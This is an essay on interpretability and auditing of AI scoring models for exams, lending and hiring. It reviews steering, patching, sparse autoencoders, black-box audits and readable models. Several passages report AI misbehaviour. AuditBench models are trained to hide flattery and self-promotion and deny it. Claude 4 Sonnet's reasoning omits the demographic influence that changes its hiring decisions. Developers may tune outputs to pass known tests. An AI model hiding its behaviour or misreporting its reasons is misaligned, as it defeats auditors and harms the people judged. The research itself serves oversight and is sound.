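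For five of the six criteria, steering by adding the matching direction raised the expected score by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. The direction for the sixth, relevance of the argument, had no detectable effect, although it was among the most distinct.

However, the matching direction's average advantage over a mismatched one was only 0.0074 points, or 1.7% of the size of the effect. Among the four criteria that both moved the score and could be measured reliably, none of the ten possible comparisons showed a detectable advantage. Using only the quarter of directions measured most reliably raised the average advantage from 1.7% to 8.3% of the effect. The seven models that agreed best with people gave almost the same result as the full set, so poor marking alone does not explain the small advantage.

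Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have "one shared control with five working handles". They suggest that the models may merge criteria that the test keeps separate, or may have learned a habit of human markers, who tend to let their overall impression of an essay influence their marks for individual traits. Human markers gave the BESTEP responses only overall marks, so the researchers cannot tell from these data which explanation is right.

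There may be a third possibility, because the experiment measured only an overall score, not a separate mark for each criterion. Suppose a marker gives an essay separate marks of 2 for grammar and 5 for vocabulary, then averages them. Adding a point to either mark raises the average by half a point, so the matching push has no advantage even though the two controls are independent. It would have one only if the marker stopped rewarding improvements to vocabulary that was already good.

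A further check by Huang and colleagues does not quite solve this problem. They removed the component that all the directions in a task share, and what remained had about the same effect as a random direction. In the example, subtracting the average of the two pushes from the grammar push leaves a push that raises grammar by half a point and lowers vocabulary by half a point, so the overall mark stays the same here too. It would be more direct to ask the model for a mark on each criterion and check whether the grammar direction moved only the grammar mark. Until someone does this, a provider has no evidence that such a model judges the criteria separately, but no one has shown that it cannot.

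### Patching and ablation

Patching starts from two texts that differ in a known way and locates the part of the model's calculation that turns this difference into a difference in score. Unlike steering, it does not require a direction for a chosen concept. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) applied patching to Themis and Prometheus as they rated summaries of news articles. Both are open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, further trained to rate texts from 1 to 5.

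GPT-4o damaged each summary in one of eight ways, for instance by swapping a name or changing a tense. The researchers then

1. ran the model on the clean summary and stored its activations;
2. ran it on the damaged summary and recorded the rating;
3. ran it on the damaged summary again, but replaced the activations at one place with those from the clean run.

They expressed the effect of the replacement as a share of the original difference:

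$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{damaged}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{damaged}}}$$

$X$ can be the expected rating. If the expected rating is 4.2 for the clean summary, 3.0 for the damaged one and 3.9 for the patched run, the effect is (3.9 − 3.0)/(4.2 − 3.0) = 0.75, so restoring the activations in that one place recovers three quarters of the lost rating.

In both models, the MLPs in the first few layers responded to the altered word at its own position. Attention around layers 13 to 15, out of 32, then carried the information to the last position, and later layers turned it into a rating. To see when the rating formed, Vasava and Jiang applied the model's final step, which converts activations into token probabilities, to every earlier layer. The probabilities of the five ratings stayed near zero through most of the layers and rose steeply around layer 26 in Themis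 and layer 25 in Prometheus. Themis typically gave a 2 when a name was wrong and a 4 when a tense was wrong.

These results cover only summaries whose rating changed when an error was added, so they do not explain why the models overlook other errors. They do offer a little evidence on how far *Inside the Scorer* applies to trained scorers. In the base model underlying Themis, information about the error took much the same route to the last position, and the rating formed two layers later than in Themis. In this case, the extra training seems to have adjusted an existing process more than it created a new one.

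Ablation removes part of a model's calculation, usually by setting that part's output to zero. If the score collapses, the part was necessary, but possibly for the model to work at all rather than specifically for marking.

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on tasks such as judging grammar or how similar two sentences are. They first located the components that a model used both to give a rating from 1 to 5 and to answer the same question with a label such as yes or no. They then removed these shared components and compared each ablation with the removal of an equally large random set of components. Removing the shared components destroyed the models' ability to judge.

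In Qwen2.5-7B, removing these components also cut accuracy on a test of clinical knowledge from 78% to 48%. Removing random components cut it further, to 20%, which is no better than guessing among four options, so the drop to 48% doesn't by itself show that the components had as much to do with medicine as with judging. In Gemma 3 12B, the targeted removal reduced accuracy more than a random one did, to 18% compared with 56%. Judging and other knowledge are apparently harder to separate in that model. Patching also recovered almost none of Gemma 3 12B's judgement on two of the five tasks.

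Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Feldhus and colleagues trace such contradictions mainly to late parts of the model that convert a shared internal judgement into the requested format. An exam provider that changes its prompt from a six-point scale to pass or fail should therefore validate the marker again, even if the model and the essays stay the same.

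### Splitting activations into features

All these methods need somebody to say in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders were meant to reduce this dependence by finding a model's concepts automatically. They start from the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers in its activations, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover these directions:

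$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The activations $x$ become a much longer list $z$, whose entries are called features, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The second formula rebuilds the activations from the features. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

so the network has to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping most features at zero. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a feature is active and gives it a label. With luck, an essay marker would turn out to have a feature for counter-arguments, and the provider could check whether it was active on the candidate's script and whether switching it off changed her score.

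In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published disappointing results from a simpler task. The task was to detect requests with harmful intent, including requests disguised in ways absent from the training examples. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. The best single feature was much worse, and combinations of about 20 features fitted the training examples but did less well on the new disguises. The team gave this research a lower priority but kept the method as a tool. The features had helped it quickly find accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. An exam provider might also want to find such differences in its own training scripts.

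Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test was unfair because even features that captured a model's concepts perfectly might not produce a better detector than an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the decision also rested on several failed applications and on known defects in the features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a conference paper from the same year, likewise found no consistent gain over simple methods. *Position* (2025) defends sparse autoencoders by arguing that the failures concern concepts researchers already knew, while the successes come from discovering new ones. This is a reasonable defence, and for exam marking it suggests using features to get ideas about what a marker responds to, then testing those ideas another way.

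Research in 2026 has raised doubts about whether the features are real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Under realistic conditions, three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%, yet all four rebuilt the activations fairly well. On activations from real language models, they compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed an important part at or near random values. The ordinary versions scored 0.90 for how easily their features could be labelled, and the partly random ones 0.87. On a test of editing the model through its features, the ordinary versions scored 0.72 and the partly random ones 0.73.

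A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature. The standard quality measures for sparse autoencoders may not help much. Chanin (2026) audited six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advises against using two, whose scores could get worse as training went on. The best measure could distinguish very different designs but was poor at distinguishing variants of the same design.

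None of these studies involved an essay marker, and the method would be expensive for a provider to try. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to train a sparse autoencoder for one layer of a model with 2.6 billion parameters. Covering all 26 layers would take about 312 hours, not including the time needed to label the 73,728 features in each autoencoder. DeepSeek-R1 has more than 250 times as many parameters.

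The field's goals have also become more modest. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, describes a shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to methods that help with specific problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic research in which simple steering worked better than complicated techniques on one of the company's own closed models.

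### What a candidate could learn from this

In the appeal example, suppose the exam provider stored the open-weight model that gave the essay a 3 and employs someone who can run these experiments. The provider could train a probe for each criterion if it had scripts with separate human marks for that criterion. The probe for argument might predict a low mark, but the provider still would not know whether the model had used that information to score the essay.

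Patching could get closer to the cause. If the provider adds a counter-argument to the essay and the score rises to 4, patching might show that most of the rise passes through attention in layers 13 to 15. The candidate can't use the layer numbers. She would want to know that a counter-argument raises the score, but the provider learned that by editing the essay, which it could have done through an API.

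The provider is more likely to find something useful if it looks for an influence that should not be there. Suppose the candidate suspects that the model marked her down for phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The provider could take pairs of essays like those of Jadhav and colleagues, calculate a direction $v$ for such phrasing, and remove it from the activations while the model marks her script:

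$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If her expected score rose from 3.27 to 3.7, while changes of the same size in random directions made little difference, she would have a good but not conclusive argument for a fresh mark from a human examiner. The pairs might also differ in grammar, which the exam may be entitled to penalise, and the BESTEP texts show that it is difficult to damage one aspect of someone's writing without affecting another. If her score did not change, the provider could rule out little more than that one direction at that one layer, and she would still not know why she got a 3.

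## Whether output tests can replace an account of the mechanism

The exam provider could edit the candidate's essay and mark it again, and studying the inside of the model that gave it a 3 would tell her little more. If that holds for scoring in general, an institution that tests the outputs well loses little by renting a closed model. Auditors and researchers have argued about this since at least 2024, mostly with lending, hiring and medicine in mind.

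The case for looking inside runs as follows:

1. Tests can cover only a tiny share of the texts a model might receive.
2. A model can pass every test and still contain something that would produce a bad decision on another text.
3. An examination of its internals would find that something.

Supporters of output testing argue that the harm to people comes from a model's decisions, which are outputs, so an auditor who measures the outputs thoroughly has measured the harm. Almost everyone accepts that these tests are incomplete, but people disagree about how much that matters in practice and whether examining the model's internals finds what the tests miss.

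Companies also have an interest in whether output tests are enough. Casper and colleagues note that when Google lobbied the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than access to its source code, and gave input and output auditing as an example.

### Five objections and O'Neil's replies

Casper and colleagues list five limits of black-box audits. A few weeks after their paper appeared, Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company does such audits, answered all five in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe.

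Casper and colleagues first argue that there are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and so miss failures that ordinary test sets don't contain. O'Neil replies that she doesn't guess, because she collects all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people. This is a strength, since the scripts that candidates wrote are more realistic than any invented essay. But a system that nobody has used yet has no historical data, and an exam provider whose closed model retires after 14 months never collects much. Historical data also contain no matched pairs, so when two groups get different results, the auditor has to work out whether the groups differed in some relevant way. Gayed could not fully settle this for German and Japanese speakers. The data may also include very few people from a small group, or none who wrote anything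 unusual.

Williamson describes a model that successfully found routes through New York, although researchers showed that it had not formed a valid map of the streets. Its performance dropped substantially when they introduced detours. This detour test was itself an output test, and it revealed a problem that a record of ordinary journeys would not have. The researchers needed a suspicion about how the model worked, but they could check it without the model's weights.

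According to Casper and colleagues, black-box access also prevents auditors from studying a system's components separately and gives them little help in repairing faults. O'Neil agrees with both points but considers neither a flaw. She thinks an audit should establish whether a group is being treated badly, and other people should find the fault. Auditors who also did repairs would have a conflict of interest, because they would gain from finding problems they could fix. This division of labour is sensible, but it requires somebody who can do the repair. An institution using a closed model can only change its prompt, complain to the provider or buy a different model. O'Neil's reply is therefore a better defence of black-box auditing than of relying on a model that only its provider can repair.

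The objection that black-box tests can mislead is harder to answer. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination although its underlying reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs for those cases alone. O'Neil says an auditor need not care about the reasoning as long as the system "*consistently*" passes, preferably on a whole battery of tests. She does not discuss developers who prepare for the tests. An exam provider that tests a closed model has to send its test scripts to the company that runs the model, even if it keeps them secret from everyone else. The studies of internal bias are relevant to consistency because a model that passes today's tests may fail after a change in the prompt.

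Casper and colleagues call black-box explanation methods unreliable, and O'Neil likewise thinks explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense". She advises auditors to test for harm instead. This suits a regulator who wants to know whether a marker penalises non-native speakers, but the candidate is asking about one script, and a marker that treats her group fairly on average can still have made a mistake with her essay.

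Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet analyse a large model's mechanism thoroughly. Their best argument for internal access is that it could provide evidence that a model lacks a particular behaviour. They give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on the user's politics.

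The same reasoning would reassure an exam provider if a marker's activations contained no trace of a candidate's first language. But models pick up a great deal about people from their names and writing, so the provider would probably find that the activations do contain this information. As Huang and colleagues' experiments illustrate, that would not establish that the information affects the score.

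### What auditors find with queries alone

If internal access helps auditors find more problems, comparing audits with and without it should show this. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a blinded test on models that predict death or dependency after a stroke. They trained eight models on records from a large clinical trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated risk for a particular subgroup, some reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and others contained an implausible jump in predictions, for example at a certain age. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times. It could submit any patient data but saw only the predictions, and the prompt did not mention planted flaws.

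Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). It also wrote a formula imitating each model, and these formulas matched the models' predictions with an average $R^2$ of 0.976. When the researchers gave it the weights of two unflawed neural networks as well, $R^2$ for those networks rose only from 0.947 to 0.951. They did not test whether the weights would help it find flaws, although there was little room for improvement.

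Astra also raised many false alarms. Of the 1,089 problem reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real but small jumps in the predictions, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. An institution that acted on every report would waste a lot of effort.

The results probably overstate how well black-box auditing would work on essay markers. Each stroke model had only 25 inputs and returned a precise number, while an essay can contain hundreds of words and a marker may return a single digit. The planted subgroups each covered between 6% and 13% of patients, so an auditor would almost certainly sample them. A marker that mis-scored essays because of one rare phrase would be much harder to catch. Liu and Yang's simple search program found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing which three kinds to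 look for.

*AuditBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison with language models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or self-promotion, and not to confess to them. It gave an AI investigator different tools and counted how often the investigator identified the behaviour. The most successful tools used only outputs. Tools that read the activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made almost no difference on another.

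These studies are evidence against the claim that auditors need internal access to find more faults, at least with today's tools. They provide less evidence about faults that appear only in circumstances nobody has tested.

### Equal approvals from a mortgage model

A model can treat two groups equally while its activations distinguish between them. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied this with mortgage applications and concluded that output audits are insufficient. Both work at the Bank of England, but the paper is a preliminary draft and does not represent the Bank's views.

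The test used 1,500 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among white Americans. Gemma 3 12B had to approve or deny each application. It approved 27.27% of those with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The decisions differed in 22 pairs, with 12 favoring the white-associated name and 10 the Black-associated name. An interval that accounts for the pairing puts the difference in approval rates between about −0.5 and 0.7 percentage points, so any average effect of the name is very small with this prompt.

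At each layer of the model, Tripathy and Buckmann calculated $\mu$, the average difference between the activations for the two versions. The length of $\mu$ grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 just before the last, then fell to about 8. Even at its peak, it was only around 1% of the size of the activations. To see whether the difference could affect decisions, they steered the model by adding or subtracting $\alpha\,\mu$, with $\alpha$ from 5 to 40.

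In layers 18 to 24, the largest push towards the Black-associated average turned almost all of 32 approvals for applicants with white-associated names into denials. Pushes in the opposite direction had little effect, as did pushes on applications that the model had denied. Qwen2.5 14B also approved the two groups at similar rates, but in that model the pushes worked best on applications with Black-associated names. In Llama 3.1 8B, the pushes mostly made the output incoherent.

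Tripathy and Buckmann infer that the model suppresses a racial association without removing it, and that the association could return. They suggest that regulators could require suppliers to show that adding such differences to a model's activations does not systematically change its decisions.

The large pushes weaken this inference. Changing the name on an application changes the activations by $\mu$ on average, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. The experiment used pushes at least five times that size, and reversing nearly all the decisions with a layer's own difference took pushes 40 times that size. Pushes this large may produce activations that never occur when the model reads a real application. The matched pairs amount to the same experiment with changes of natural size, and they showed no detectable effect.

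The control experiment does not remove the doubt. It used pairs of names from the same racial group, and the differences between them reversed far fewer decisions. But these differences were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same $\alpha$ gives a much weaker push. A fairer control would scale them to the same length as the original differences. The same problem affects a further test, in which adding a difference from layer 46 at layer 24 reversed every approval at $\alpha = 10$. The difference at layer 46 is far longer than the one at layer 24, so it may have worked better because it was larger.

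A supplier could therefore fail the proposed test because its model encodes an association between names and race, even if the association never influences a decision. Passing would be more informative, but only if the test covered the right layers and the model still gave coherent answers.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to ordinary use, a second language model searched for instructions that would widen the racial gap without openly asking for discrimination. In the most successful of four runs, Gemma approved 37.6% of new applicants with white-associated names and 10.0% of those with Black-associated names. In the least successful, the figures were 19.6% and 17.8%. The original equality therefore depended on the prompt, and a lender that tested one prompt and then adopted another could badly misjudge its model.

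This is a good argument for retesting after every prompt change, but it does not show that the lender needs the weights. The 27.6-point gap is in the outputs, and even a modest matched-pair test would reveal it. A lender using a closed model can run that test, though not on every prompt that somebody might write later.

Tripathy and Buckmann also trained the model to deny applicants with Black-associated names. They needed only 500 pairs of applications, an adapter with 5,888 adjustable numbers in one layer, and less than a dollar of computing time. Because they trained directly for this result, it is weak evidence that the model already had a latent bias. A useful further test would be whether the same method could make the model deny applicants from an arbitrary group with as little data and computing. The experiment does show how easily someone with access to the files could tamper with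 an open-weight model, so an institution has reason to control who can alter its copy.

### Hiring tests with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found hidden bias by making the output test more realistic. They gave models real CVs, with names changed to signal race and gender, and had them decide whether to interview each job candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. In a simple version of the task, the models showed almost no bias, which agreed with earlier studies.

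The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With a description of Meta, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all closed models, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed these gaps, but they came back when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (For that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone.) Across the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

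One might suspect Meta's own statements about diversity. Karvonen and Marks removed them from the description, and the gaps remained about the same size.

The researchers also looked for signs of the bias in the models' written reasoning. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of them. The researchers found the bias entirely by comparing decisions, which supports O'Neil's view of what an audit should measure. But the outcome of an audit depends heavily on the test, since an auditor who used only the simple version would have passed the same models.

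Access to the activations helped reduce the bias. For each layer of the open-weight models, Karvonen and Marks calculated a direction that separated the two racial groups in a set of artificial texts, and did the same for gender. During the hiring task, they set every candidate's value along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. This adjustment reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. Nobody can make this adjustment through a standard API, so a customer with a biased closed model would have to keep rewording the prompt and retesting.

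The internal method also helped the researchers interpret one result. They removed the names from some CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network, either at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The models could have been responding to race or to something else about the colleges, such as their prestige, and switching colleges changes both. But adjusting the race direction, which came from separate texts, greatly reduced the gap. This is evidence about why the gap exists that Karvonen and Marks could not easily have got from outputs, though they don't claim that it isolates race as the only cause. It could matter to an employer that has to decide whether its model is using a college as a stand-in for race.

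Internal findings can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tested two much smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented university and job applicants. In one set of admissions tests, Gemma accepted 62% of applicants with white-associated names and just under 50% of equally qualified applicants with Black-associated names. Telling Gemma not to discriminate sometimes made the bias worse or led it to reject everyone.

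They gave each profile names associated with four racial groups, recorded acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, and calculated the standard deviation of the four decisions. The bias score is the average over all profiles, multiplied by 100. It is zero if names never matter and can reach 50. They then searched Gemma's activations for the part where race affects the decision, and found a set of 500 directions among 2,048. Replacing each applicant's values in these directions with the average reduced the bias score in admissions from 13.5 to 5.8. Doing the same with a set of directions found for hiring reduced the hiring score from 8.6 to 5.3.

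The directions found for admissions also worked in hiring. But when Nguyen and Tan presented the admissions profiles as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the same adjustment cut the average acceptance rate from 41% to under 4%. The bias score fell, but mainly because the model rejected almost everyone. The directions transferred even less well in Llama.

The two studies used different models and methods, so they do not directly contradict each other. Karvonen and Marks's directions worked in situations quite unlike the texts they were derived from. Still, Nguyen and Tan's result is a reason not to assume that an internal finding holds more widely than an output test. An institution that edits its model's activations has to check the outputs again whenever it changes the prompt, as it would with a closed model.

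### The comparison with human examiners

Some philosophers think it is unreasonable to demand an account of the mechanism. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that people's decisions are often opaque too, and worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects their argument but sets it out as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. The second is that, if so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

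Research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, which Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society, gives some support to the claim about people. The researchers think people want algorithms explained because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. In education, Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* that essay feedback tools often rely on explanations of grades without checking whether those explanations reflect how the grades came about.

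A model is easier to test than a person in one respect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that AI systems suit black-box audits because an auditor can query them repeatedly. An exam provider can send a model the same essay a hundred times under different names, which wouldn't work with a human examiner, who would notice the repetition.

An opaque model may still be less acceptable than an opaque examiner. If one examiner dislikes informal writing, a few hundred candidates lose marks, and a second marker may catch it. A model with the same dislike applies it to every script in the country, and running it again will not catch the problem because the second mark comes from the same model. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure makes a related objection, that comparing a human mind with a neural network ignores the institutions in which people reason. Examiners, for example, have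 a shared mark scheme, standardisation meetings and colleagues who can ask them to justify a mark. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, but only for two kinds of situation.

The double-standard argument is therefore a reason not to require a complete account of a model's computations, but it is no defence for an institution that has neither tested its model thoroughly nor arranged for a person to reconsider the script.

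### Accuracy with a partial explanation

One compromise is to require a partial explanation of the mechanism as well as accurate outputs. Ferrara and Qunbar, who work on educational measurement, argue that this should be enough if the marks are as accurate as those of human examiners. The compromise is attractive because older scoring engines are already used in roughly this way. An exam provider can list the main features that affect the score and accept that the rest is hard to interpret.

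Whether this is enough depends on what the explanation leaves out. Suppose a provider finds a formula based on features in the rubric that predicts its model's scores with an $R^2$ of 0.976, the average for Astra's formulas. The unexplained part has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.976} \approx 0.15$ times that of the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of one mark, the formula is typically off by about 0.15 of a mark. That makes no difference for most candidates, but it could decide the result for someone close to a boundary. It would also be unfair if the unexplained part were always negative for speakers of one language. The provider can check for such a pattern by comparing groups, without knowing its cause.

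"As accurate as human examiners" also needs a definition. Most studies measure accuracy as agreement with human marks, but Williamson reports that agreement alone is insufficient according to both research and industry guidance. She distinguishes between systems meant to predict human marks, to complement human judgement, to replicate human marking with its flaws, and to improve on human marking. Each aim needs different evidence. For instance, a model that had copied its examiners' biases could predict their marks but could not improve on their marking.

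Ferrara and Qunbar's compromise is therefore reasonable for a particular exam if the provider has shown that the known features belong to the construct and that the unexplained part does not systematically harm any group. It does not justify using the same model in a different exam. Williamson likewise finds that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and asks for evidence specific to the qualification, its candidates and its question types.

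### Four questions, two kinds of evidence

What an institution can learn from outputs depends on which of the four questions about explanation it is trying to answer. In the table, "internals" means the weights and activations. The conditions for output tests also apply to an institution that has access to the internals.

| Question | What outputs can settle | Under what conditions | What needs internals |
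|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system reward in general? | The average effect of any feature someone thinks to test, and differences between groups | Realistic texts, enough cases from each group, the exact prompt and model version in use, and new tests after any change | Evidence about why an effect exists, such as whether a preference for certain colleges works through race |
| Why did this candidate get this result? | Whether a suspected influence changes her score, and whether a written explanation contains a factual mistake | The original version still runs, and repeated runs separate the effect from chance | Evidence that a particular influence passed through the computation for her script; no current method gives a complete account |
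| What change would have altered the result? | Nearly everything: edit the essay and score it again | The same version and settings, repeated runs, and edits that change only what they are meant to change | Nothing essential, though gradients can suggest which edits to try |
| Which internal computation produced it? | Only that some proposed accounts are wrong, because they predict different scores | The competing accounts make different predictions that someone can test | Everything else, using changes to the activations of a realistic size and controls of equal size |

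## Splitting the task so that the score can be traced

An exam provider that wants to explain its scores can split scoring into two parts instead of using a model that goes from essay to score in one opaque step. A language model only lists what a response contains, such as a particular claim or piece of evidence, and a short formula turns that list into a score. Anyone with the list and the formula can recompute the score by hand.

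### The argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for building systems that people can read. She objects to the usual practice of fitting an explanation to a model that nobody understands. Such an explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, the institution could use the explanation and discard the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether hers is one of them. It can also predict the model's outputs from factors the model does not use. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in American arrest data, so a formula based on race might imitate a model that uses age and criminal history but not race.

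Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate than a black box, though many people assume it must be. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, and which can require more than 130 pieces of information. She compares it with three rules that predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The rules and COMPAS had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. She therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well.

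*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a reason why simple models can do so well. For many problems, especially those with noisy outcomes, a large number of different models are about equally accurate, and some of them are likely to be simple.

Critics have replied in several ways. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917, while a readable model that adds up one curve for each input reached a slightly lower 0.900. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) argues that the real trade-off lies in the specialist work needed to make a readable model equally accurate. Rudin accepts that this work can be considerable, but thinks that a flawed high-stakes model costs more. Readable models may also not help the people who read them. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine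 Learning* (2025) reports a study of public policy decisions in which such models had no inherent advantage in explainability.

For exams, the most important objection to Rudin's claim is that it is strongest for tables whose columns each have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) accepts the claim for tables but doubts that it holds for images and sound. Essays pose the same difficulty, because a single word means little by itself. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues class text with images and sound as "raw" data and acknowledge that neural networks currently have the advantage there. They maintain that interpretable neural networks can match the accuracy of opaque ones, but their evidence comes mostly from computer vision.

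Something therefore has to read the essay before a formula can score it, and the system's designers have to choose how much of the decision to leave to that reader.

### From counting words to detecting concepts

The earliest scoring engines used code written by programmers, rather than a trained model, to measure features such as an essay's length, sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary. A regression then turned the measurements into a score. E-rater is one of these engines. Research on them goes back to work by Page in 1966, according to *Decision-Level Ordinal Modeling for Multimodal Essay Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026).

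These engines could approximate human marks, but Kucia and colleagues note that later analyses found them weak on argument and the organisation of a whole text. Handwritten code can count words but cannot recognise a good counter-argument. If a candidate is told that she lost marks because her sentences were short, the explanation may be faithful, but she would still have grounds for complaint. *Beyond Holistic Scores* describes wide criticism of such engines on this point, particularly for argumentative writing.

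Concept bottleneck models replace the handwritten measurements with learned ones. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, express the design as

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

Here $g$ is a neural network that reads the input $x$ and predicts a set of concepts people have chosen, and $f$ computes the result from those concepts alone. In one of the two tests, $g$ took knee x-rays as input and predicted ten clinical features, such as bone spurs, and $f$ computed an arthritis grade from them. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that one prediction and recompute the grade.

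On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the best one misidentified 19.9% of birds and the ordinary network 17.5%. Two other versions, which learned the concepts separately from the final task, each got about 24% wrong. The best version learned both together, so training could adjust the concepts to improve the final answer. This can make a decision harder to trace, because a number labelled "wing colour" may also carry other information.

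The design works only if the concepts are the only input to $f$. In *AutoSCORE* (2025), one language model picks out the parts of a response that match the rubric, and a second assigns the score using both that list and the original response. The list may well help the second model, but the score can still depend on anything the student wrote, so correcting the list would not settle an appeal.

*EssayCBM* (Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied a true bottleneck to essays, using eight concepts including thesis clarity, use of evidence, grammar and critical thinking. Accuracy barely changed, going from 80.7% to 81.1% with one text-reading network and from 80.7% to 79.4% with another. However, "critical thinking" is nearly as open to dispute as the grade. A candidate who gets a low mark for it would want to know why, but the network that produces the mark is opaque.

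Several of the same researchers tested a more elaborate version in *REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They report that it graded 64.2% of school essays correctly, compared with 62.0% for an opaque scorer built on the same network, but its predictions for individual concepts matched the reference labels only 63.8% of the time. They also simulated a teacher changing the predicted concepts. Wrong replacements lowered accuracy by 30 to 45 percentage points, so the grade does depend on the concepts, but correct ones helped little or not at all. The simulation changed the concepts the system was most confident about, many of which were probably right already, whereas an appeal would more often concern one it was unsure about.

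### Fifteen statements and a sum

Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, tried to avoid vague concepts by using only things that a person could point to in the response. They begin with what candidates, test developers and users of the scores need from an explanation, and derive four principles:

- **Faithful:** the explanation reflects the computation that produced the score.
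- **Grounded:** the computation starts from features that people can understand and identify in the student's work.
- **Traceable:** the scoring consists of well-defined steps, each with a clear input.
- **Interchangeable:** a person can carry out any of the steps and replace the machine's result.

Asking a language model to justify its score fails the first principle. Highlighting the words that mattered most fails at least one of the others, because nobody can take over that step and continue the calculation. These principles are hard to meet. In a 2023 competition to score mathematics answers for the main American national school assessment, several entries came close to human accuracy, but none met the organisers' criteria for interpretability.

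Their own system, AnalyticScore, scores answers of one to five sentences in three phases.

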